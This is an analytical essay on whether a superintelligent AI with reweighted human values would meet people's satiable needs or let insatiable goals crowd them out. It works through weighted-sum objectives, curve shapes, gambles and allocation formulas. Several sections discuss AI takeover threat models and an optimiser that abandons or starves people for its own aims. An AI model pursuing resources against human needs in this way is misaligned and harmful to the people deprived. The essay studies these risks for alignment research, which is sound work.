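# Satiable and insatiable values in an AI with reweighted human values

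## The claim that human needs are cheap to meet, and the objection to it

AI alignment research studies how to make the goals of AI systems fit people's interests. Much of it concerns superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. Such a system could come to control most of the resources people now control, and many that nobody has yet reached. Engineers who try to give it human values may well get something close but wrong. They might include every human value in the wrong proportions, so that the system cares about companionship, health and beauty, but gives beauty far more weight than people do.

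Some researchers think that people could live tolerably beside an AI with reweighted human values. Human needs would take up only a small share of the system's vast resources, so it would meet them even if it cared about them only slightly. Critics reply that if even one of the system's goals were insatiable, pursuing it would use up those resources and leave little or nothing for anyone else. Both arguments rely on economic reasoning, and some background in economics makes them easier to judge.

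### Objectives as weighted sums

The simplest way to write down a set of goals is to add them up. For each value, let v(r) stand for how well that value fares when it receives an amount r of resources, such as energy, matter or computing power. Multiply each value by a number, its weight w, and add the results:

U = w₁·v₁(r₁) + w₂·v₂(r₂) + … + wₙ·vₙ(rₙ), where r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ R

R is the budget, the total that the system can allocate. An optimiser picks the amounts r₁ to rₙ that make U as large as the budget allows. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the research group AI Impacts defines utility maximisation more broadly, as always doing what maximises a particular utility function, given a particular set of beliefs. Whether real AI systems will behave this way is an open question, but both arguments assume that they will, at least roughly.

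Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling every weight leaves every choice the same. A weight also depends on the units of the value it multiplies, so saying that an AI "gives human welfare a weight of 0.01" is meaningless unless we also know what one unit of welfare is and how much the other values contribute.

To allocate one more unit of resources, an optimiser multiplies each value's marginal value, the gain from that unit, by the value's weight and picks the largest result. If a unit used on housing would raise the housing value by 4, and housing has a weight of 0.5, the unit adds 2 to the total. If the same unit would raise the art value by 3 at a weight of 1, it adds 3, so art gets the unit even though housing has the larger raw gain. The optimiser also moves units it has already assigned whenever that would raise the total.

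The marginal value of resources usually falls as they increase. The first loaf of bread, for example, matters more than the hundredth. The dispute centres on two kinds of value that differ in how far marginal value falls. A modest, finite amount of resources can fully or almost fully meet a satiable value, whereas more resources can always raise an insatiable value, without upper limit.

### Reweighted objectives and missing values

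A reweighted objective contains every human value, but with weights that differ from the human ones. An objective that omits a value gives it a weight of zero. An optimiser may behave very differently with a small weight than with a weight of zero, even though the two weights are close.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a small model. The designer of a content recommendation system cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is the unweighted sum of the four levels. The squares of the levels can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the limited screen space. Utility is highest when each level is 5, for a total of 20.

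If the system's objective contains only ad revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which is harder and more expensive to measure, then at the optimum both rise to about 7.1, diversity and well-being drop to zero, and the designer's total falls to about 14.1. The drop to zero is an example of a general result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system optimises an objective that omits some attributes and settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were any higher, the system could lower it and use the freed budget to raise an attribute in its objective.

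Their theorem covers only omission, but the same set-up also applies to reweighting. If diversity and well-being are put back into the objective at half the weight of the other two, the optimum becomes about 6.3 each for revenue and engagement and 3.2 each for diversity and well-being, and the designer's total is about 19. Halving the two weights therefore lowers the designer's total by 5 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for deleting them.

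This mildness depends on the squares, which make each further step in revenue use more of the budget than the step before. At some point, a unit of budget therefore adds more value when used for diversity, even at half weight. If every step used the same amount of the budget, a unit used for revenue would always add twice as much value as a unit used for diversity, and the system would use none of the budget for diversity. A positive weight therefore secures a share only if marginal values fall in the right way.

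A well-known example of a missing value comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned against building superintelligence. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It finds one highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time. Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored, because boredom is a particular product of human evolution. He thinks most possible optimisers would explore only as much as was useful, then keep repeating the best option they had found.

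The desire for novelty makes each repetition of a pleasure worth less than the one before. Without that desire, the marginal value of another replay never falls, so an ordinary satiable pleasure becomes an insatiable value. A mind that gave novelty a tenth of its human weight would tolerate more repetition than people would, but it would still have some reason to vary its day.

The example also casts some doubt on the weighted sum. Deleting one term from a sum loses only what that term contributed. Yudkowsky argues that losing novelty spoils the other goods too, which suggests that human values combine more like factors in a product, where a single zero makes the whole product zero. He thinks more than one omission would be this destructive, though not every one. To the extent that he is right, the weighted sum makes the case for optimism look stronger than it is, because it leaves out the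 damage that losing one value does to the others.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, return to the example of an AI given every human value except novelty in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do not expect this outcome, because engineers skilled enough to load everything except novelty would almost surely be skilled enough to stop the AI before it acted on the mistake. They use the example to distinguish loading only some human values from loading all of them with some at a low weight, and they say a low-weighted value eventually becomes prominent once the other values are saturated. Much of their pessimism therefore rests on the expectation that human values will be missing or distorted, and that part would not apply to an objective that merely reweighted them.

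### The claim in premises

The optimistic argument about a reweighted objective runs as follows.

1. The things people need are satiable: a finite and fairly modest amount of resources meets them.
2. That amount is a tiny share of what an advanced AI could command.
3. The AI's objective gives these needs a positive weight.
4. The AI spends its resources where its objective gains most.

So the AI meets people's needs, and its unusual weights affect only what it does with the rest.

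The argument that human needs take few resources to meet shows only that the AI would do little harm to the satiable part of what people care about. The desire for food, shelter, safety and a decent planet may well be satiable. Some people also want things without any obvious limit, such as a civilisation that spreads across as many galaxies as it can reach. An AI that met every modest need but kept the galaxies would deprive them of nearly everything they hoped for.

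The least contested premise of the optimistic argument is that meeting human needs would take few resources. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model the arrival of AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They think output growth could then rise towards the historical pace of growth in computing power, 20 to 30 per cent a year, assuming that energy and hardware do not run short. At 25 per cent a year, an economy grows about 70,000-fold in fifty years, so a need that took one per cent of output at the start would take about one part in seven million at the end. Critics of the optimistic argument accept this premise. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) puts the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth at less than a billionth. He objects that the small share makes no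 difference to an AI that places no value on meeting human needs.

The remaining premise is that the AI gives human needs some positive weight. Its main defender is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argued in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* that sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources that even a very small preference for doing so could be enough. Still, he put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about half in the same comment. He and Soares disagree mainly over whether an AI would have even that small preference, and in a form that people would recognise as concern for them.

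### The objection, and the two claims inside it

Soares and Yudkowsky are the best-known proponents of the objection. Its usual form has these premises.

1. The objective of a real AI system will have many components, and its designers will not have chosen most of them.
2. Among so many components, at least one is likely to be insatiable.
3. An optimiser sends each unit of resources wherever it adds most to the objective.
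4. A satiable component stops absorbing resources once it has enough, and an insatiable one never does.

So the insatiable component takes everything it can, and the satiable concerns of people lose out.

The objection applies even if the AI dislikes no one. Growiec and Prettner make the same point about AI takeover in general, arguing that it requires only a conflict between the AI's objectives and people's, for instance over energy or computing power.

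The conclusion contains two claims, and the premises support the first better than the second. The first is that the insatiable value gets the surplus, the resources left after the satiable values have received their share. This follows however small the weight on the insatiable value is, because once the satiable values have enough, another unit spent on them adds nothing or almost nothing, and any steady gain elsewhere is larger. The second is that the insatiable value crowds out the satiable ones, reducing what they receive because the same resources bring more gain elsewhere. This depends on how much the AI values units that people still need, which the premises don't specify.

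Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of resources to allocate. Human needs take 10 units, each of which adds 5 to the AI's weighted objective, and further units spent on people add nothing. The AI also has one insatiable value, which is linear, so every unit spent on it adds 1. To maximise its objective, the AI gives people their 10 units and spends the other 990 on the linear value. Every premise of the objection holds and 99 per cent of the resources go to the insatiable value, but people have lost nothing they needed.

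If the weight on human needs is cut to a tenth of what it was, each of the 10 units adds only 0.5, less than it would add if spent on the linear value. The optimiser then gives people nothing, so crowding out is complete. Meeting the needs would still take only one per cent of the budget, and their weight is still positive, so the optimistic argument also fails here even though all its premises are true. Both arguments omit the comparison between what the first units spent on people add to the AI's objective and what those units would add elsewhere.

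Soares and Yudkowsky's wording fits the narrower claim. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page on the book's website, they write that an AI with one unsatisfied preference will want to spend all the universe's "remaining resources" on it. Taken literally, that phrase describes the surplus. They add that leaving people alone would require the AI to give up some resources, though not very many, so it would need a reason to do it. A positive weight on human needs is such a reason. Whether it is strong enough depends on its size relative to the AI's other weights and on how quickly the marginal value of meeting those needs falls.

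## What makes a value satiable or insatiable

Whether a value is satiable depends on how v(r), the measure of how well it fares, changes as its resources r increase. Four shapes of the graph of v(r) against r are enough to work through the dispute.

### Four shapes

The simplest shape is a threshold, where v(r) = 1 if r ≥ c and v(r) = 0 otherwise. The value of steel for a bridge works roughly this way. Half the steel needed to span a river is useless, and once the bridge is built, more steel doesn't improve the crossing.

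A saturating curve has the formula v(r) = 1 − e^(−r/k), where e is about 2.718 and k sets how quickly the curve levels off. It starts at zero, rises steeply, then flattens as it approaches 1, which it never reaches. It gets to 63 per cent of that limit when r equals k, 95 per cent when r is 3k, and 99.3 per cent when r is 5k. Similarly, the first heater in a cold house makes it liveable, while the fifth changes almost nothing.

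The logarithm, v(r) = ln(1 + r), also starts at zero and climbs more and more slowly, so the beginning of its graph looks much like a saturating curve. But it has no upper limit. Once r is large, each doubling of r adds about 0.69 to the value. A thousand units give 6.9, and a million give 13.8.

The fourth shape is a straight line, v(r) = a·r, with a constant slope a. The linear value in the previous section's example has this shape.

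### Ceilings, diminishing returns and satiation

"Bounded", "satiable" and "having diminishing returns" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A value has diminishing returns if its marginal value falls as resources grow. It is bounded if it has a ceiling, and satiable if modest resources bring it to that ceiling or very close.

The logarithm has diminishing returns, since its marginal value is 1/(1 + r), but it is insatiable because it has no ceiling. The threshold is satiable when c is modest, but its returns do not diminish in the usual way, because all of its value comes from the unit that completes c.

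Every satiable value is bounded, but some bounded values are insatiable for all practical purposes, as the saturating curve shows. Its marginal value is positive at every r, so more resources always help a little. It counts as satiable only because the definition allows a value to be almost fully met, and only if k is modest. If k is the energy use of a small town, five times that much energy brings the value to 99.3 per cent of its maximum. If k is the output of a galaxy, the value still has a ceiling, but an agent with the resources of one solar system would be nowhere near it and would treat the value as almost linear. At a hundredth of k, the curve is at 0.00995, half of one per cent below the 0.01 reached by a straight line with the same starting slope.

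In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, one of the better-known statements of the optimistic view, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) expect superintelligence to bring so much growth that a small fraction of world output could nearly max out many values with diminishing returns "over reasonable expenditure brackets". They call these values "resource-satiable". But a value can only be nearly maxed out if it has a ceiling as well as diminishing returns. If a value is the natural logarithm of its resources, raising them from 1,000 units to 100,000 adds 4.6, and the next hundredfold increase adds 4.6 again, so growth never brings it close to a maximum. Over the range of spending that anyone has observed, a curve with a ceiling and a curve without one can look alike.

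### Betting the world on a coin toss

In a 2025 interview, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who led that work, explained satiable and insatiable values with a gamble in which you stake the whole world on a 50 per cent chance of doubling it. If one world already gives you nearly everything you want, you have a great deal to lose and almost nothing to gain. If the value you get keeps growing with resources, the second world may be worth as much to you as the first.

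Suppose an agent holds R units of resources and picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Declining the bet gives it v(R). Accepting gives it an expected value of half of v(2R), because all four shapes are zero when resources are zero. The agent therefore accepts if v(2R) is more than twice v(R), declines if it is less than twice, and is indifferent if it is exactly twice.

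If v is linear, v(2R) is exactly twice v(R), so the agent is indifferent to an even-odds double-or-nothing bet. If the odds are even slightly better, it accepts, and it keeps accepting each time the bet is offered. Suppose it starts with one world and plays ten rounds, each with a 51 per cent chance of winning. It has about a 0.12 per cent chance of ending up with 1,024 worlds and otherwise has none. The expected result is 1.22 worlds, so the agent prefers this to keeping the world it has.

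An agent with a logarithmic value always declines, because 2 ln(1 + R) equals ln(1 + 2R + R²), which is larger than ln(1 + 2R) for any positive R. An agent with a saturating value also declines, because v(2R) equals v(R) multiplied by 1 + e^(−R/k), which is less than 2.

With a threshold at c, an agent may decline a double-or-nothing bet, accept it or be indifferent, depending on how much it already has. An agent that has c declines, because winning would add no value and losing would remove all of it. An agent with at least half of c, but less than c, accepts whatever the odds, because it can reach c only by winning the bet. An agent with less than half of c is indifferent, because even a win would leave it short. The table gives the lowest chance of winning at which an agent would take the bet, for a threshold of 10 units and a saturating curve with k = 10.

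| Units held before the bet | Threshold | Saturating curve | Logarithm | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indifferent at any odds | 52% | 63% | 50% |
| 7 | Any chance above zero | 67% | 77% | 50% |
| 1,000 | Only certainty | Practically certainty | 91% | 50% |

Bostrom's gamble is therefore a good test for linear values but a poor one for satiable values in general, because an agent with a logarithmic value turns it down even though that value is insatiable. Testing whether a value has a ceiling requires raising the prize. An agent with 1,000 units and a logarithmic value will stake them all on a fair coin once the prize passes about a million units. If its value instead follows the saturating curve, no prize is large enough, because the agent already has nearly the maximum value, and a half chance of the maximum is worth only half of it.

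Satiable and insatiable values both give uncomfortable results with gambles. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas contrast "timid" theories, which allow an agent to pass up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny extra risk, with "reckless" ones, which require it to give up any sure thing for a tiny chance of a large enough gain. Timid theories include moral views that set an upper bound on total value. They argue that timidity tends to require implausibly extreme risk aversion. It can also make an agent's best choice depend on events in remote parts of space and time that it cannot affect, because the agent has to know how much value exists elsewhere to work out how close the total is to the upper bound.

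Recklessness leads to a problem in the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. There is a half chance of winning 2 units, a quarter chance of winning 4, and so on, so each possible toss adds 1 to the expected value and the total is infinite. An agent with a linear value would therefore pay any finite price to play. A logarithmic value makes the expected value of this gamble finite, but prizes that grow fast enough make it infinite again. Only a value with a ceiling keeps it finite however fast the prizes grow.

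People's answers about such gambles are harder to interpret. Bostrom and colleagues note that most people would much rather have certain power over one life, their own, than a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of none. The expected number of lives is one either way, so this preference rules out a linear desire for power, but it is weaker evidence about whether that desire has a ceiling. Many people may have a threshold at power over their own life, which is not interchangeable with a stranger's. The gamble with the world is also hard to interpret, since someone might refuse it because the other people at stake have not agreed to it.

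### Absolute and relative needs

The best-known discussion of satiation in economics is John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Keynes predicted that the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, and asked whether people would then have enough.

He answered by dividing human needs into two classes. We feel absolute needs whatever the situation of other people, and relative needs only if meeting them lifts us above others and makes us feel superior. He thought absolute needs might be met quite soon, but that relative needs may be insatiable, because "the higher the general level, the higher still are they".

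Keynes considered a need satisfied when people would prefer to put their further energies into non-economic purposes. A need can be satisfied in this sense without being satiable in the sense used here. For example, if the value of housing grows logarithmically, it has no ceiling, and a larger house would always make someone a little better off. They might still decide that an afternoon with friends is worth more. The point at which a need is satisfied depends on how much the person cares about the alternatives.

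Relative needs are hard to satiate because the amount that would satisfy them depends on what other people have. Suppose everyone would be content with 20 per cent more than the average income. At any given moment, a finite sum would bring any one person to that threshold. But no distribution can satisfy everyone, since people cannot all be above the average. If all incomes double, the thresholds double too, so this kind of economic growth brings no one closer to contentment.

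In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom applies Keynes's distinction to an extreme case, a "plastic" world in which technology can supply almost anything on demand. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explains in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that some goods would stay scarce even there because they are positional. For example, not everyone can come first in a contest, however many resources go into it.

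Rank has a ceiling, though, because nobody can do better than a secure first place. The demand for resources becomes endless because rivals keep responding to each other's spending. An AI that wanted to be superior to much weaker rivals might need few resources to stay ahead, but this is still a concern because it could also stay ahead by keeping them poor.

Keynes expected that people would eventually work about fifteen hours a week, mostly to satisfy a lingering need to be busy. They still work far more than that. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes this to the well-off taking most of the gains from higher productivity since working hours stopped falling in the 1980s. If so, many people never reached the standard of living at which Keynes expected them to cut back, and their long hours are weak evidence that their wants are insatiable.

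### Oxygen, family and knowledge

Soares and Yudkowsky use oxygen as an example of a satiable preference on the If Anyone Builds It website. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but few people on land keep a growing stockpile of oxygen canisters. A preference for oxygen fits either a threshold or a saturating curve with a small k. It stays satiable only if the diver is content with reasonable assurance of having enough, because complete certainty is impossible and pursuing it could use resources indefinitely.

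They describe wealth, nice experiences and the acclaim of one's peers as "somewhat less satiable", because most people would take an easy opportunity to become vastly richer. But this shows only that the marginal value of wealth is above zero, which is true everywhere on a saturating curve too. A better test would be how much people would give up for the extra wealth. Keynes also distinguished loving money as a means to the enjoyments of life from loving it as a possession. If those enjoyments are satiable, so is the desire for money only as a means to them, but the desire for money for its own sake has no natural stopping point.

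A good life for one's family looks satiable if "family" means the people in it now, because a house, good medical care, education and time together take a finite amount of resources. It looks less satiable if family includes descendants, since each generation may need little but the line has no last member. Keynes mocked the "purposive" man who does not love his cat, only his cat's kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens, and so on forever. Much longer lives would have a similar effect, and Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence could lead fairly soon to technology that frees human lifespans from ageing. A family that lived on indefinitely could manage on a modest amount each year, but the total would grow in proportion to the years, and an agent trying to secure the whole future in advance would want to set aside far more than a yearly budget suggests.

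Knowledge is harder to classify because it can take any of the four shapes. The wish to know whether a particular theorem is true is a threshold, because a proof settles it. The shape of the wish to know as much as possible depends on how quickly further facts lose interest. If each new fact matters half as much as the one before, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2. If the second fact matters half as much as the first, the third a third as much and so on, the total is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which has no upper limit and grows roughly like a logarithm. Both have diminishing returns, so knowing that each fact matters less than the one before is not enough to tell them apart.

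The shape of v(r) also depends on how hard it is to get more of what the agent wants. Suppose a scientist values every discovery equally, however many came before, so that value is linear in the number of discoveries. If each discovery takes twice the resources of the last, the number of discoveries grows only with the logarithm of the resources, and so does the value.

### How wording decides the kind

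Concern for people could mean wanting everyone now alive to live well, or wanting as many good lives as possible. The first value is satiable because it covers about eight billion people, each of whom needs a finite amount of resources. The second has no upper limit, and it is linear in resources if each additional good life takes about the same amount and counts equally.

The difference between satiable and insatiable values is enormous at the scale of resources an advanced AI might reach. In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues estimate that a civilisation from Earth could reach 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars, enough for something like 10³⁵ biological human lives over the remaining lifespan of the universe, or around 10⁵⁸ minds running on computers. Eight billion people are less than one part in 10²⁵ of the smaller figure. An AI that cared only about the people now alive could therefore satisfy its values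 with a tiny fraction of these resources, whereas one that wanted as many good lives as possible would have a use for all of them. The second AI would eventually run out of stars, because the reachable universe is finite, but it would still want more.

"As good a life as possible" falls somewhere between satiable and insatiable. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom cite Derek Parfit's observation that it is difficult to imagine a life millions of times more worth living than that of the best-off people, but there is no conceptual barrier to having millions of times more lives. On this view, the value of a single life may have a ceiling even though the value of a population doesn't. Shulman and Bostrom are less sure that one life is so limited. They argue that digital minds might get far more benefit than humans from the same resources in several ways, not only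 through population size, though they consider the qualitative ways less certain.

Small changes in wording can have equally large effects. An AI could satisfy "everyone who ever lives lives well" by ensuring that few people are born. "Nobody goes hungry" is satiable, but whether "nobody eats worse than their neighbours" is satisfied depends on what the neighbours eat.

These differences hardly show with the resources people have today. Someone who wants everyone now alive to live well and someone who wants as many good lives as possible can agree on nearly every practical question, from vaccines to famine relief, because so many people are still in need. They would disagree only once those needs were met and a large surplus remained. The same is true of an AI trained on human choices, since people made all those choices with modest resources, and the choices fit both concerns about equally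 well.

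## How an optimiser divides resources between two values

Once each value is written as a specific function of resources, a short calculation can compare how much the first units spent on people would add to an AI's objective with how much they would add elsewhere.

Suppose an AI has a budget of R units and two values. One is a concern for people, v, with weight wₕ. The other is some other aim, g, with weight wₒ. If x units go to people and y to the other aim, the AI chooses x and y to maximise

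wₕ·v(x) + wₒ·g(y), where x + y = R.

A real objective would contain many more values, but g can stand for the best use the AI has for resources it doesn't spend on people.

### The rule for the best split

Write v′(x) for the marginal value of resources spent on people and g′(y) for the marginal value of resources spent on the other aim. Moving one small unit from the other aim to people gains wₕ·v′(x) and loses wₒ·g′(y). At the best split no move in either direction helps, so

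wₕ·v′(x) = wₒ·g′(y),

unless one side already has nothing. People get nothing if the first unit spent on them would add no more than the last unit spent on the other aim, that is, if wₕ·v′(0) ≤ wₒ·g′(R).

This rule is reliable only when marginal values never rise, meaning that each extra unit adds no more than the one before. An optimiser can then reach the best allocation by handing out units one at a time, each to wherever it adds the most. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026), which is about dividing a language model's computation among problems, proves this general result and credits it to Fox (1966) and Federgruen and Groenevelt (1986). The proof starts from the best allocation, where no transfer of a single unit helps. Since gains never rise, any larger rearrangement is a combination of such transfers, so it can't help either.

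### A satiable concern and a linear aim

Let the concern for people follow the saturating curve v(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k), and let the other aim be linear, with g(y) = y. The marginal value of the concern starts at 1/k and falls as e^(−x/k). The marginal value of the other aim is always 1. The rule becomes

(wₕ/k)·e^(−x/k) = wₒ.

Here r = wₕ/(k·wₒ), which is what the first unit of resources spent on people adds to the objective, divided by what that unit would add if spent on the other aim. Solving the equation gives x = k·ln r, and with this spending the concern reaches 1 − 1/r of its ceiling. If r is 1 or less, people get nothing.

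| r | Resources for people | Share of the concern's ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9k | 99.9% |
| 100 | 4.6k | 99% |
| 10 | 2.3k | 90% |
| 2 | 0.7k | 50% |
| 1 or less | 0 | 0% |

Each tenfold cut in the weight takes the same amount of resources, 2.3k, away from people, but the harm varies widely. Cutting r from 1,000 to 100 lowers the concern's satisfaction by less than one percentage point, while cutting r from 10 to 1 lowers satisfaction to zero. How large an error in the weight would leave the concern with nothing therefore depends on how far above 1 its ratio starts.

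*ZEBRA* (2026), a method for dividing a budget among the phases of a job done by language models, uses the same formula. It also assumes saturating curves, and it assigns each phase an amount of the form k·ln r. A phase gets nothing if its first dollar would add less quality than a dollar spent elsewhere.

The budget R does not appear in the solution. If r is 1,000 and k is 10 units, the AI gives people the first 69 units it has and puts every later unit towards the linear aim, so people get the same amount from a budget of a thousand units as from a budget of a trillion. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. A shopper with quasilinear preferences would buy the same amount of bread at any income above a certain level. An AI with r below 1 will therefore not become generous once it is rich. The optimistic argument relies mainly on the abundance of resources, which makes no difference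 here.

### A satiable concern and a logarithmic aim

Stuart Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) describes a robot that can move one square left or right each turn. The robot is unsure whether the correct reward function rewards each turn in the left square or each turn in the right square, and it considers the left slightly more probable. The probabilities act as weights on the two rewards. Because both rewards are linear, the robot goes left and stays there forever, however small the difference in probability. If both rewards instead have slightly diminishing returns, so that they are still almost linear, the best policy is to keep returning to both squares.

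Something similar happens if the AI's other aim is logarithmic, with g(y) = ln(1 + y), because its marginal value, 1/(1 + y), keeps falling. When people's needs take up only a small part of the budget, y is nearly R, and the last unit spent on the other aim adds only about wₒ/R. The solution is then approximately

x = k·ln(wₕ·R/(k·wₒ)),

which grows with R. Each tenfold increase in the budget gives people another 2.3k and cuts the remaining shortfall to a tenth.

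Suppose the budget is 10²⁶ watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output, k is 10¹¹ watts, and the weight on people is one trillionth of the weight on the other aim. The expression inside the logarithm is then 10⁻¹² × 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹¹, or 1,000, so the concern for people reaches 99.9 per cent of its ceiling. This takes about 7 × 10¹¹ watts, less than one part in a hundred trillion of the budget. A weight of a trillionth is enough because the other aim already has so many watts that one more barely raises it.

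The result is sensitive to k. If k were 10¹³ watts, about half the power people use today, the same weight would bring the concern only to 90 per cent. The result is even more sensitive to R. With k at 10¹¹ watts, a budget of 10²⁴ watts brings the concern to 90 per cent, and one of 10²³ watts or less leaves people with nothing.

That last figure is a serious problem for the optimistic reading, because all the sunlight that reaches Earth carries less than 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. The calculation treats R as available all at once, but a real AI would have to start on Earth and build up to 10²⁶ watts. If it divided its resources afresh at every stage, it would neglect people throughout the period when their survival was at stake. An AI that planned its entire future in advance might keep them alive for later, depending on what the early resources were worth to its growth, which the formula doesn't include.

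The logarithm also needs a scale, s. The curve ln(1 + y/s) is nearly straight until y approaches s. If s were 10³⁰ watts, raising the budget from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ watts would do almost nothing for people. In the comments on *When Goodharting is optimal*, a reader raises a version of this worry, asking whether an AI that is unsure how quickly returns diminish will let the candidates with the most slowly diminishing returns dominate. The reply is to put the candidates on a common scale first.

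### A concern that is met in full or not at all

Now let the concern be a threshold, worth 1 once people have c units. The rule of equal marginal values fails here, because the first unit adds nothing and neither does any other until the last. The AI has to compare two complete plans. It spends c units on people if

wₕ ≥ wₒ·(g(R) − g(R − c)),

and otherwise spends nothing on them. If the other aim is linear, the condition is wₕ ≥ wₒ·c, and the budget again drops out as long as it covers c. If the other aim is logarithmic and the budget is large, the condition is roughly wₕ ≥ wₒ·c/R, which grows easier to satisfy as the AI gets richer.

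Small errors in the weight are more dangerous with a threshold than with the saturating curve. On the curve, a concern whose ratio falls from 1.01 to 0.99 loses very little, because the AI was already giving people almost nothing. But suppose that meeting a threshold takes 10 units, each worth 1 to a linear aim. An AI that gives the threshold a weight of 10.1 meets it completely, while one that gives it 9.9 spends nothing on it.

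The outcome also depends on how well the AI searches. An optimiser that allocated units one at a time would gain nothing from giving people the first nine, so it would never give them the tenth, even at a weight of 100. People would lose out because of a flaw in its search method, even though its objective clearly favoured them.

Concern for people is also more likely to be a collection of thresholds than a single one. If each person's needs form a separate threshold with the same weight, and the other aim is linear, the AI decides separately whether to meet each person's needs. It would look after a healthy adult who needs little, but could abandon someone whose medical care took a hundred times the resources. A designer who listed "concern for people" as one item in the objective might not expect this.

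When the budget is tight, the thresholds also compete. Suppose an AI has 10 units and three thresholds that cost 6, 5 and 5 units and add 8, 6 and 6 to the objective. The 6-unit threshold adds the most per unit, but meeting it leaves too few units to meet another, for a total of 8. Meeting the other two instead adds 12. With many values, the best combination becomes hard to find. *DELMU* (2018), a paper on sharing capacity in wireless networks, adapts an argument from Udell and Boyd that dividing resources is NP-hard when the values mix linear, logarithmic and S-shaped curves, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem becomes easier when resources are plentiful and the marginal use for them is linear, because the optimiser can then decide on each threshold separately.

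### Two logarithmic values

If both values are logarithmic, the rule becomes wₕ/(1 + x) = wₒ/(1 + y). For large budgets, x/y ≈ wₕ/wₒ, so each value's share of the budget is about equal to its share of the total weight. Weights of 1 and 99 then give people about one per cent of the budget, however large it grows.

Here the concern for people is insatiable, so it still receives a share of the resources that would otherwise be surplus. At a weight of one trillionth, the optimiser would allocate it 10¹⁴ of 10²⁶ watts, more than a hundred times what the saturating concern received at the same weight. As total resources grow, both values gain in proportion.

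Reweighting nevertheless does lasting damage in this case. Suppose people would have split the budget evenly and the AI gives them one per cent. They get a fiftieth of what they would have chosen, however large the budget grows, which is a loss of about 3.9 on their logarithmic scale. Whether that counts as a disaster depends on how much one per cent amounts to. It may be a bitter loss for people who want a large part of the universe, even though they live in great comfort.

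### When the other aim crowds people out

When the concern for people is satiable, the surplus goes to the rival aim, whether that aim is linear or logarithmic. In the earlier example, with a budget of 10²⁶ watts, the logarithmic aim received all but a few parts in a quadrillion. Whether the rival aim also takes resources needed to satisfy the concern for people depends on how much one more unit would add to it when it already has nearly the whole budget.

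Whether a value has a ceiling therefore doesn't determine whether it crowds people out. A logarithmic value has no ceiling, yet it takes almost nothing from a satiable concern once the budget is large enough. A saturating value with a scale of 10⁴⁰ watts has a ceiling, but at a budget of 10²⁶ watts its marginal value has barely fallen, so it crowds people out just as a linear value would. A square-root value lies between the linear and logarithmic cases. Its marginal value is 1/(2√y), so a hundredfold increase in the budget makes the comparison of marginal values ten times more favourable to people.

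If the rival's marginal value keeps falling towards zero, a large enough budget will protect people, however small the positive weight on them. If it falls only to some floor, extra resources stop helping people once it reaches that floor. Adding a very small linear component to an otherwise logarithmic aim would create such a floor, which is one reason the number of values an AI has matters.

### Why better technology may not help

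The optimistic argument relies on technology to make human needs a smaller and smaller part of what an AI can produce. Productivity enters the formula in a less convenient way. Suppose each unit of resources produces a units of the goods that people need, or b units of what the linear aim wants, and measure k in those goods. The ratio becomes

r = (wₕ·a)/(k·wₒ·b).

If technology improves a and b by the same factor, r does not change. Meeting people's needs to any given level takes fewer resources, but the AI does not meet them any better. If r was 0.5 before a hundredfold improvement, people still get nothing afterwards, although feeding them would take only a hundredth of the resources it did before.

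The ratio r depends on relative productivity, so if the AI gets a hundred times better at serving its linear aim and no better at serving people, r falls a hundredfold. If r starts at 1,000, it drops to 10, and the concern falls from 99.9 per cent to 90 per cent. If r starts at 10, it drops to 0.1, and the concern falls to zero. Such lopsided progress leaves people poorer even though the AI becomes far richer.

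With a logarithmic aim, by contrast, changing b doesn't change the best split, because ln(b·y) = ln b + ln y, so b only adds a constant to the objective. People therefore gain from any improvement in a and lose nothing from improvements in b.

Armstrong gives a reason to expect the lopsided kind of progress. Making people's lives flourish is a complicated goal, whereas raising a variable meant to record flourishing may be easy. He argues that an optimiser weighing many candidate goals will divert effort to the ones that are easy to advance, much as the winner of an auction tends to be whoever overestimated the prize. With enough candidates, some will be easy by chance. His argument concerns an AI that is uncertain what its goals should be, but the same arithmetic applies to one that holds several goals with fixed weights.

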